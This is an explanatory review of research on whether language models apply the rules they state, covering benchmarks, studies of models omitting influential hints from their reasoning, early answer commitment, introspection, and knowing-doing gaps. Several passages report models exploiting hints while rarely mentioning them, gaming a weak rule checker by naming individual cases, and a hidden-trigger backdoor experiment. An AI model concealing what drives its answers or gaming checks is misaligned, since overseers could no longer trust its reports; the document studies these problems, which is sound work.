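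Scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't show that the model applied the rule itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write, test and revise programs that transform the grids. The computer then does much of the rule application by running these programs.

The games show more closely how a model uses its rules, because it writes notes as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model recorded game mechanics as short logical rules and wrote plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In its maker's set-up, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This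 suggests that finding the rules is now the harder step in these games.

However, ARC Prize did not grade the rules in the notes or check each move against them. A player can also see when a move fails and try something else, while a ConceptARC solver has to produce the whole grid without feedback. The model may therefore sometimes misapply a rule in a game and still finish the level with a few extra actions.

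## Whether the stated rule is the rule the model used

Even if every move in a game agreed with the model's notes, the model might not have used the notes to choose its moves. The same doubt applies to any experiment in which a model states its rule. *A2RBench*, for example, has models state the rule they inferred and uses that statement to judge whether a right answer came from a general rule or from overfitting to the examples. This works only if the model got its answer from the rule it stated.

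### How a right rule and a right answer can be unconnected

A model can solve the opening puzzle by adjusting the output of the most similar example. If someone then asks for the rule, the model can go back to the examples and state that the first two numbers become the sum of the second and third. Both replies are right, but the model didn't use the rule to get its answer. A model can also settle on an answer and then write a rule that justifies it.

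People can use a pattern they can't describe, as the psychologist Arthur Reber found in his studies of how people learn artificial grammars. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) point out in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* that the same could be true of language models.

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but they use the word in different ways. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) separates two requirements for a self-report. It should be accurate, meaning it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning it arises from the process it describes. The rule in the example above fits the model's answer but is not grounded.

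The simplest test of accuracy is to run the stated rule on new inputs and compare the results with the model's answers. Another is to change the puzzle's test list, for example from [3, 4, 7] to [60, 4, 7]. The stated rule still gives [11, 11, 7], but a model that adjusts the nearest example no longer has a similar one to adjust. An experimenter can also stop the model partway through its reasoning and ask for an answer, which can show whether the model had settled on its answer before stating the rule.

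### Running the stated rule on new cases

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models 64 strings of words, each labelled true or false according to a hidden rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They altered half of the strings, for example by misspelling a word, to make the rule less ambiguous. The table covers the three kinds of rule on which each model labelled most accurately.

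| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels ordinary strings | 99.0 | 100 |
| Labels strings altered in a new way | 89.8 | 93.1 |
| Picks the right rule out of two | 44.8 | 100 |
| States the rule | 7.3 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 labelled almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state the rule. Part of the difference may be that this version of GPT-3 had no training in following instructions.

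Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly on ten kinds of rule. In 200 attempts, it never stated the rule correctly. For each kind of rule, they also trained it on correct explanations of the other nine and then tested it on the one left out. It still scored zero on seven of the ten.

This resembles Reber's finding, but GPT-3 may not have been using the intended rules. When the researchers left one type of alteration, Markdown formatting, out of the training, the model scored above 90% on strings altered that way for only three of the ten rules. It may have learned a mix of cues that can't be described briefly. Even if the model had stated the rules correctly, that would not have shown that it used them. As Sherburn and colleagues note, a model could state whatever rule seems most likely from the examples, without drawing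 on how it labels them.

Loo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 112 logical rules that psychologists had used with people. GPT-4 saw descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", learned which objects counted as "wudsy", stated a rule for the word and then labelled the next few objects. The researchers turned each stated rule into Python code and ran it on the same objects.

GPT-4's labels agreed with its own rule 96.3% of the time on the 34 rules that need only "and", "or", "not" and similar terms. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 (44.1%). For example, when the true rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", GPT-4 settled on "rectangle or triangle", which was right for 93% of the objects it had seen.

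The 96.3% figure is limited evidence that GPT-4 used the rules it stated. Those rules also gave the correct label for 90.1% of the objects it had already seen, so a model that labelled by the true rule while stating a different one would still score about 90%. The other 78 rules, which compare an object with the rest of its set, are a better test. GPT-4 never ended with the right rule on any of them. In a sample of 16, its stated rules fitted only 76.6% of the earlier labels, but its new labels followed those rules 95.5% of the time, so it was clearly labelling in line with its stated rules even where they were wrong.

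GPT-4 wrote the rule and the labels in the same reply, with the rule first. Loo and colleagues think both probably come from a common internal representation, but the labels would also agree with the rule if GPT-4 simply read the rule it had written and applied it. GPT-4 also labelled better when it did not have to state a rule. Late in each sequence, it scored 98.7% without stating a rule and 93.4% when stating one on the simpler rules, and 73.7% and 68.7% respectively on the harder ones. So when GPT-4 only had to label, it probably did something other than follow the rule it would have stated. The same caution applies to ConceptARC, where over 90% of the models' grids matched their stated rules.

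### Whether models mention what changed their answer

Most tests of reasoning-trained models add a cue to the input. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases where the cue changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the cue.

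| Switched answers that acknowledge the cue (%) | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| Black square beside the right answer in every example | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Answer planted in the model's earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

R1 acknowledged the professor cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. When the cue was the user asking "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged it close to 0% of the time.

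The black square is the most relevant cue here because the prompt doesn't explain it. The model has to induce from the examples that the square marks the right answer, then apply that rule to a new question. R1 mentioned the rule in a quarter of the cases where it seems to have followed it. That is far more often than the ordinary models did, but it means R1 usually used an induced rule without stating it. A few of these cases may be accidents, since models also changed 1% to 5% of their answers for no particular reason.

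Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models learn to leave out such cues because their training scores the whole reply, and a reply that admits to following a professor looks worse. When they had GPT-4o score pairs of replies with the same final answer, it preferred the one that didn't acknowledge the cue 63% to 71% of the time. A reward for the final answer alone would treat the two replies equally. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the scoring models that companies use.

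Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used six types of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and R1 39%. Traces that omitted a hint the model had used were longer than traces that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning on final answers made models mention hints modestly more often, but the improvement levelled off. Models rewarded for exploiting a hint learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the answer.

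Young repeated the test with the same six types of hint on 12 openly released reasoning-trained models. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, and one included a direct instruction to use the information.

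The measured rate also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies for these figures, but Young also classified the same replies with a combination of keyword matching and three other models. By that method, R1 scored 94.8%, and Qwen3.5-27B rose from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%). R1's measured rate of acknowledging what influences it is 39%, 59%, 75% or 95%, depending on the hints and the judge, so none of these is a fixed property of the model. The comparison between R1 and V3 is more reliable because both faced the same cues and the same judge.

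An experimenter who reads only the final reply, as O'Brien and colleagues did with GPT-5, may also get a different account from the one in the reasoning trace. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a simpler explanation is that a short final reply leaves out most of what the trace contains.

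These tests measure only whether a model omits an influence that pushes it towards a wrong answer. A model that fails to mention a professor has not necessarily misstated a rule. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a model that mentions harmful influences may still not mention the patterns that lead it to the right answer.

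### Cutting the reasoning short

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, studied when a model's answer becomes fixed. They let the model write its reasoning trace, then cut the trace off after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. This gave a sequence of answers, starting with one made with no reasoning.

Averaged over four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions. When it did, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The paper's title is based on these two averages, but the tasks differed greatly.

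| Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed (%) | Reasoning written after the last change, where there was one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7 | 41 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 36 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 65 |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 19.4 | 43 |

In the maths problems, the reasoning usually did determine the answer. Removing it entirely lowered accuracy by 60 points, compared with 15 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, kept its first answer on only 8% to 10% of the maths problems. Applying a long rule is much more like solving these problems than like picking a tool from a list, so the reasoning probably helps determine the answer there too. This agrees with the theoretical argument that some procedures need written steps.

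An answer that stays the same is also only weak evidence that the reasoning was for show, because the model may have guessed correctly and then checked the guess. Datta and colleagues identify the last change in the answer by looking back over the finished trace, but when that change occurred, another could still have followed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid forcing an answer. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write a few lines of working on easy questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and give its verdict at the end. At every token they calculated how probable the model made each verdict:

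δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Zhang and colleagues counted the model as committed once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2, which corresponds to about 88% confidence, and never switched back. This happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. In a task that compared two sums, the verdict came after 37 tokens on average, so the model had settled almost at the start. It also settled early on some wrong answers. The researchers say this does not prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful. Sums this small may not need written steps, and when the researchers pushed δ the other way inside the network, the verdict did not reliably change.

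Neither experiment involved inducing a rule, but the same method would work for one that did. An experimenter could cut the trace just before the sentence that states the rule and have the model answer from there. If the answer is already right and stable at that point, the stated rule did not produce it. If the answer becomes right only after the rule appears, and changes when the experimenter substitutes a different rule, the stated rule probably produced it.

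### Stating a rule learned in training

Some researchers teach a model a hidden rule by fine-tuning and then ask the model to describe it. They know the true rule, and they can ask for the description in a separate conversation, so the model can't infer the rule from its earlier answers.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports such an experiment with GPT-4o. The researchers invented people whose preferences were sets of weights on five features. They trained the model on the choices these people would make but did not show it the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer of washing machines gives noise a weight of −80 and price −20, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.25 and price 0.75 scores −35, and a louder, cheaper one with noise 0.5 and price 0.25 scores −45, so the buyer chooses the quiet one.

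*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) estimated the weights behind GPT-4o's choices, and these correlated with the true weights at 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weights GPT-4o reported correlated with the ones it used at 0.54. Training on examples of accurate reports raised this correlation to 0.74 on new subjects. Before any fine-tuning, it was only 0.10, so the model was not just guessing what a typical buyer wants.

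Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and tracked both abilities during training.

| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights reported and weights used | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to apply the rule well before it could state it, and training never rewarded it for stating anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the reverse of what they did. These models resemble Reber's participants more closely than fine-tuned GPT-3 does, because the researchers measured the rule each model was using.

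In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model described its behaviour without such a delay. The researchers trained it to answer in French whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The rate at which it reported this behaviour stayed near zero until it had acquired the behaviour, then quickly rose above 50%. Answering in French is much easier to describe than five numerical weights, which may explain the difference.

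Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether accurate reports were grounded in the information the models used to choose. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new person's choices, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. Then they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contributions to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. This suggests that the accurate models drew partly on the same stored information for both tasks.

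The accurate models all started from the 3,000-step version and the inaccurate ones from the 1,000-step version, so the difference between them might reflect the longer training rather than the accuracy of their reports. A separate experiment makes this less likely. When the researchers let a smaller model store what it learned only in the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate, so where the model stored the rule affected whether it could state it.

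GPT-4o has no thinking mode, and Atkinson and colleagues' main results do not compare Qwen3's two modes. These experiments therefore show that a stated rule can be grounded, but not that reasoning training makes stated rules more grounded. A rule stored in a model's weights may also be harder to describe than one the model has just worked out from examples in its prompt.

### When a rule only has to predict

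A rule that predicts a model's answers can be useful even if the model did not use it to produce them. For example, someone could use the rule to predict how the model will classify the next patient.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models against this standard. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. They made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after reading it. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

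gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as the explanations written for users, and making models reason harder brought little further benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had both people and models make the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues also describe its results as positive.

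Most of this gain does not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the others. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from information that any competent model would include in its explanation of the case. The remainder was small but appeared in all five families.

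For 6% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, every predictor was wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

To show that a model used the rule it says it induced from examples, an experimenter should collect the rule and the answers in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy one from the other. The experimenter should then use a program to apply the rule to new inputs for which rival rules give different results, and compare the program's output with the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The rule should also predict those answers better than a rule that another model states from the same examples. The four ordinary models in *Beyond Prediction* were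 far from meeting this standard, because their stated rules often contradicted their own correct labels. GPT-4's logical rules did much better, but only in a test where the model wrote the rule just before the labels.

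## Experiments that vary the training or the thinking

To find out what reasoning training contributed to a model's rules and answers, an experimenter has to compare two models, or two states of one model, that differ in little else. Scoring the rules and answers separately doesn't show this contribution.

A comparison between o3 and GPT-4o doesn't meet this condition. The game experiments by Jin and colleagues used a GPT-4o version from August 2024 and an o3 version from April 2025. OpenAI could have changed the training data and much else in those eight months, and it has not published the size of either model. If o3 does worse at finding a secret chess rule, its reasoning training is only one possible cause.

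Results on SLR-Bench, the rule-finding puzzles that Helff and colleagues used, give a rough idea of how much the other causes matter. Each puzzle describes trains labelled eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". On the second-hardest of four tiers, GPT-4o found a general rule for 2% of the puzzles and GPT-5 for 77%. The chat version of GPT-5, which Helff and colleagues presume had no reasoning training, found one for 34%. If they are right, 32 of the 75 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have come from something other than reasoning training. However, the chat version wrote about nine times as much as GPT-4o, so it may have learned to reason at length to some degree.

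Switching thinking on and off in a single model keeps the weights the same, so any change in the score comes from the reasoning trace. This comparison can't show what the training did to the weights, because both modes share them. With thinking off, the model may even perform worse than it did before the training, which could explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was less accurate than an ordinary Qwen model at tracing programs when it wrote no reasoning trace.

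Some companies release an instruct version and a thinking version of the same base model. Comparing them shows the combined effect of all the differences in their training, which usually include the answers the model learned to imitate as well as the reinforcement learning.

Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires testing the same model before and after that training, and the training takes a lot of computing power. Helff and colleagues used 64 high-end processors for about two days to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. Most such experiments therefore use small models, and their results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

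### More and less thinking in one model

Helff and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The table covers the 250 hardest train puzzles. The last column counts answers that fit the examples only by naming individual trains or cars.

| Reasoning effort | States a general rule (%) | Names individual cases instead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 23 | 7 |
| High | 44 | 24 |

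Helff and colleagues emphasise the last column as evidence that models use some of their extra thinking to exploit a weak check. But the share of genuine rules also rose more than fivefold, which is some of the clearest evidence that thinking can help induction. In other experiments, thinking hurt induction. For example, He and colleagues reported that it lowered accuracy on the rules behind picture puzzles, though there are reasons to doubt their figures.

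A long search suits the train puzzles better than it suited the special chess rules, because the train rules combine a limited set of attributes listed in the prompt, such as a car's colour.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies how a model acts on its beliefs, rather than how it finds rules. The researchers decoded the beliefs of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from its internal activations and compared them with its actions, both before and after it reasoned. The gap shrank after reasoning, but the decoded beliefs also became less certain. Almost any action is compatible with a vague belief, so the smaller gap may not mean that the model acted on its beliefs more reliably. The measure also depends on a statistical model of gpt-oss-20b's preferences, which predicted only 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% after.

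### Thinking and instruct versions

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and ordinary models, in matched pairs where possible. The 15 models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the habits and reasoning failures in 15,282 of their answers. The recovery rate in the table is the share of answers that were correct despite at least one failure.

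| Recovery rate (%) | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, maths problems | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| VisualPuzzles, picture puzzles | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on 14 subjects | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| MathVista, maths with pictures | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| MMMU, subject questions with pictures | 32.9 | 33.8 |
| LogiQA2, logical arguments | 11.1 | 24.5 |

Thinking models recovered two to three times as often as instruct models on the first three benchmarks, which Nyandwi and colleagues say reward step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, the instruct models recovered more often and were more accurate overall, at 58.4% against 54.1%. The instruct models skipped necessary steps in 34% of their LogiQA2 answers, compared with 20% for thinking models. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that LogiQA2 rewards quick recognition of an argument's form.

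The recovery rate includes every "lucky guess", a correct answer from wrong reasoning, because GPT-4o's list of failures includes lucky guesses. GPT-4o also had the correct answer while marking, which may have led it to find more failures in wrong answers.

A narrower analysis avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-4B attempted each of 250 maths problems eight times, and the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. In the thinking version, attempts in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than those in which it didn't. In the instruct version, the difference was 8 points. For considering alternative hypotheses, the difference was only 5 points in the thinking version. This fits the theoretical argument that reasoning helps mainly by repairing slips. But maths problems rarely require the solver to induce a rule, so considering alternatives might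 matter more in inductive puzzles.

Some self-correction appears before reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested two versions of Olmo-3-7B, an openly released model, from before its reinforcement learning stage. The version fine-tuned for thinking already corrected itself in 34.5% of its answers, compared with 1.0% for the instruct version. The benefit of thinking may shrink in larger models. On MathVista, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL led by 18.3 points at 2 billion parameters and by 1.7 points at 32 billion.

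*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures something closer to the gap between induction and application. A model judges whether a task needs an external tool, and the experimenters check whether it then calls one. They take the share of cases in which the model judges correctly but fails to act, and subtract the share in which it acts correctly despite a wrong judgement. When every task needed a tool, the difference was 42.6 points for the instruct version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the thinking version.

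The drop is large, but a difference near zero doesn't mean that judgement and action agree, since a model that made each kind of mismatch in 20% of cases would also score zero. Because every task needed a tool, a model could also close the gap by calling tools more often.

### Practising one kind of reasoning at a time

If training improves application, it might also improve induction indirectly. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested how practice at one kind of reasoning affects the others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to imitate solutions written by larger models, without reinforcement learning. There were three tasks:

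- **Deduction:** find true or false values that make a logical formula true
- **Induction:** predict the next number in a sequence, such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110 (the answer is 106, because the pattern is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3)
- **Abduction:** work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true

Combining two student models, two teacher models and four training methods produced 16 trained models for each task. The table, based on the published scores, shows how many improved on the task they were trained on, and how many of those also improved on the other tasks.

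| Practised task | Improved on it, of 16 | Also improved on deduction | Also improved on induction | Also improved on abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 12 | – | 9 | 9 |
| Induction | 11 | 7 | – | 7 |
| Abduction | 11 | 4 | 5 | – |

Cao and colleagues call deduction a "universal donor" because practising it improved other kinds of reasoning most often, but some of the gains in the opposite direction were larger. Practising deduction raised Llama's induction score from 32% to at most 40%. Practising induction on solutions by the Qwen teacher raised Llama's deduction score from 14% to between 24% and 35%, and practising abduction on that teacher's solutions raised it to between 34% and 42%.

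Qwen3-8B started out much better at all three tasks, and training often made it worse. Training it on induction with the Llama teacher's solutions lowered its deduction score from 80% to between 34% and 73%. The teacher itself scored only 33% on deduction, so imitating it may have replaced good reasoning habits with worse ones. On tests in ordinary language, Cao and colleagues again rank deduction training first, but Llama's highest average, 59.2%, came from training on abduction.

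These results provide little evidence about the gap between induction and application. The deduction task requires searching for values that work, whereas applying a rule usually means following a procedure. The induction task is scored only on the next number, so a model can fail it by missing the pattern or by misapplying it.

### Computing the right action and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested calculation separately from action. They described a room of coloured buttons to Gemma2 27B, a Google model released before reasoning training became common. Each button gave a random reward around an unknown average, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. They told the model to write out the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, calculate each button's value and act on the result.

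UCB adds a bonus to a button's average reward, and the bonus shrinks with each press. In the simple version that appears in some of the paper's examples,

value = average reward + √(1 / number of presses)

A red button with an average of 1.13 after three presses has a value of 1.71, and a green one with an average of 0.54 after four presses has a value of 1.04. An untried button has infinite value, so the player must press every button once before pressing any of them again.

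Gemma2 27B identified the most valuable button in 87% of its calculations but pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 21% and 58% are shares of all steps or only of steps with correct calculations. If they are shares of all steps, a correct calculation led to the right press 24% of the time rather than 21%.

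Pressing the best button tried so far is a mistake only while others remain untried. Most of the mismatch is therefore one repeated error, in which the model calculates that it should try a new button but doesn't. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button first, it almost matched UCB's results, so its problem was exploration rather than a general inability to act on its calculations.

The error may also have lost the model little reward. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, Gemma2 27B lost less reward than UCB, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the shortness of the game. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark in which a model manages stock from week to week, makes the related argument that tests of single decisions can show that a model knew the right action and didn't take it, but not how much the failure hurt the model's results.

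Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning, using the buttons' payouts as the main reward. After training, both models lost less reward. When there were ten buttons, the share that the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons tried further, from about 50% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 70%. When the smaller model was trained without written reasoning, it barely matched the level it had reached before training, when prompted to reason step by step.

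According to the paper's abstract, this training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But the researchers measured that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, and they used reinforcement learning only on the two smaller models. The smaller models explored more, a behaviour the larger one lacked, but nobody knows how often their presses followed from their calculations.

*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options. PaperGuide-7B, a small model trained to read scientific papers, took the right action after 50.3% of its correct calculations, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A random choice would be right a third of the time. But the two models identified the best option in only 16.5% and 13.7% of steps, which is below chance, so many replies probably contained no usable calculation. The result is therefore weak evidence that training narrowed the gap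 between identifying the best option and choosing it.

*OraclePhys* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, in which a model was trained to predict how building structures respond to changes. The model predicted well when the prompt described the changed structure, but its accuracy was 0.147 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt gave the original structure and an instruction such as "add braces to story 3". Reinforcement learning on the second kind of prompt closed the gap completely, as did supervised training on about 4,000 correct answers. Letting the model write out its reasoning added nothing in three planned comparisons. Practice with the second kind of prompt seems to have mattered more than the training method.

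Some models from 2026 still fail to act on lessons they have stated. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four models controlled a real Toyota Corolla. After each attempt, they wrote down what they had learned, and these reflections were largely accurate. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 49% to 100% over its attempts and Claude Fable 5.1's from 9% to 45%, but Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first turn. Grok correctly concluded that it should send each command before the previous one ran out, but on its next attempt, all three of its commands arrived after the car had stopped. It may have been unable to reply fast enough to follow its own rule.

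### Reinforcement learning on inductive puzzles

No published study appears to train a model by reinforcement learning on inductive puzzles and then score both the rules the model states and its application of them, though several come close.

When Helff and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B with the weaker of their two checks on rules, its scores under both checks stayed close for about the first 250 steps. After that, the weaker check's score kept rising while the stricter check's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. So the reward stopped improving the model's general rules halfway through training. A program applied the rules throughout, so the experiment didn't test the model's own ability to apply them.

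Their results also include two larger Olmo models, one of which had a longer run of the developers' usual reinforcement learning. The extra training didn't help with induction. The model with the longer run found a general rule for 81% of the easiest puzzles, compared with 99% for the other model, and both found one for 11% and 2% of the puzzles on the two hardest tiers. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle, but chance is unlikely to explain an 18-point difference over 250 puzzles.

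In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on both rule induction and rule application. A single model invents short Python programs and practises three tasks on them: predicting a program's output (application), finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program from examples (induction). To earn the induction reward, the new program must also work on examples the model hasn't seen, so memorising the visible ones isn't enough. The prompt also includes a short description of the hidden program, because many programs would fit the examples alone.

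This training raised the average maths score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 23.9 to 39.1 and its coding score from 56.6 to 61.6. Zhao and colleagues also tracked performance on tasks like those in training, but only on predicting outputs and finding inputs, so the results can't show whether induction improved more or less than application.

Other training experiments also leave out part of what is needed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on altered arithmetic but scored only its answers. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to choose better tests but scored only the rules they guessed. *Beyond Prediction* scored both rules and labels, but the model gave its labels directly, without applying the rule it had stated.

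The method of Zhao and colleagues could supply the missing measurement, because its induction tasks reuse programs from the other two task types. The model could write a program from examples, then predict that program's output on a new input without running it. Running the program in Python would show whether it was right and whether the model had followed it. Repeating the test on the same programs before and after training would show whether rule induction or rule application had improved.
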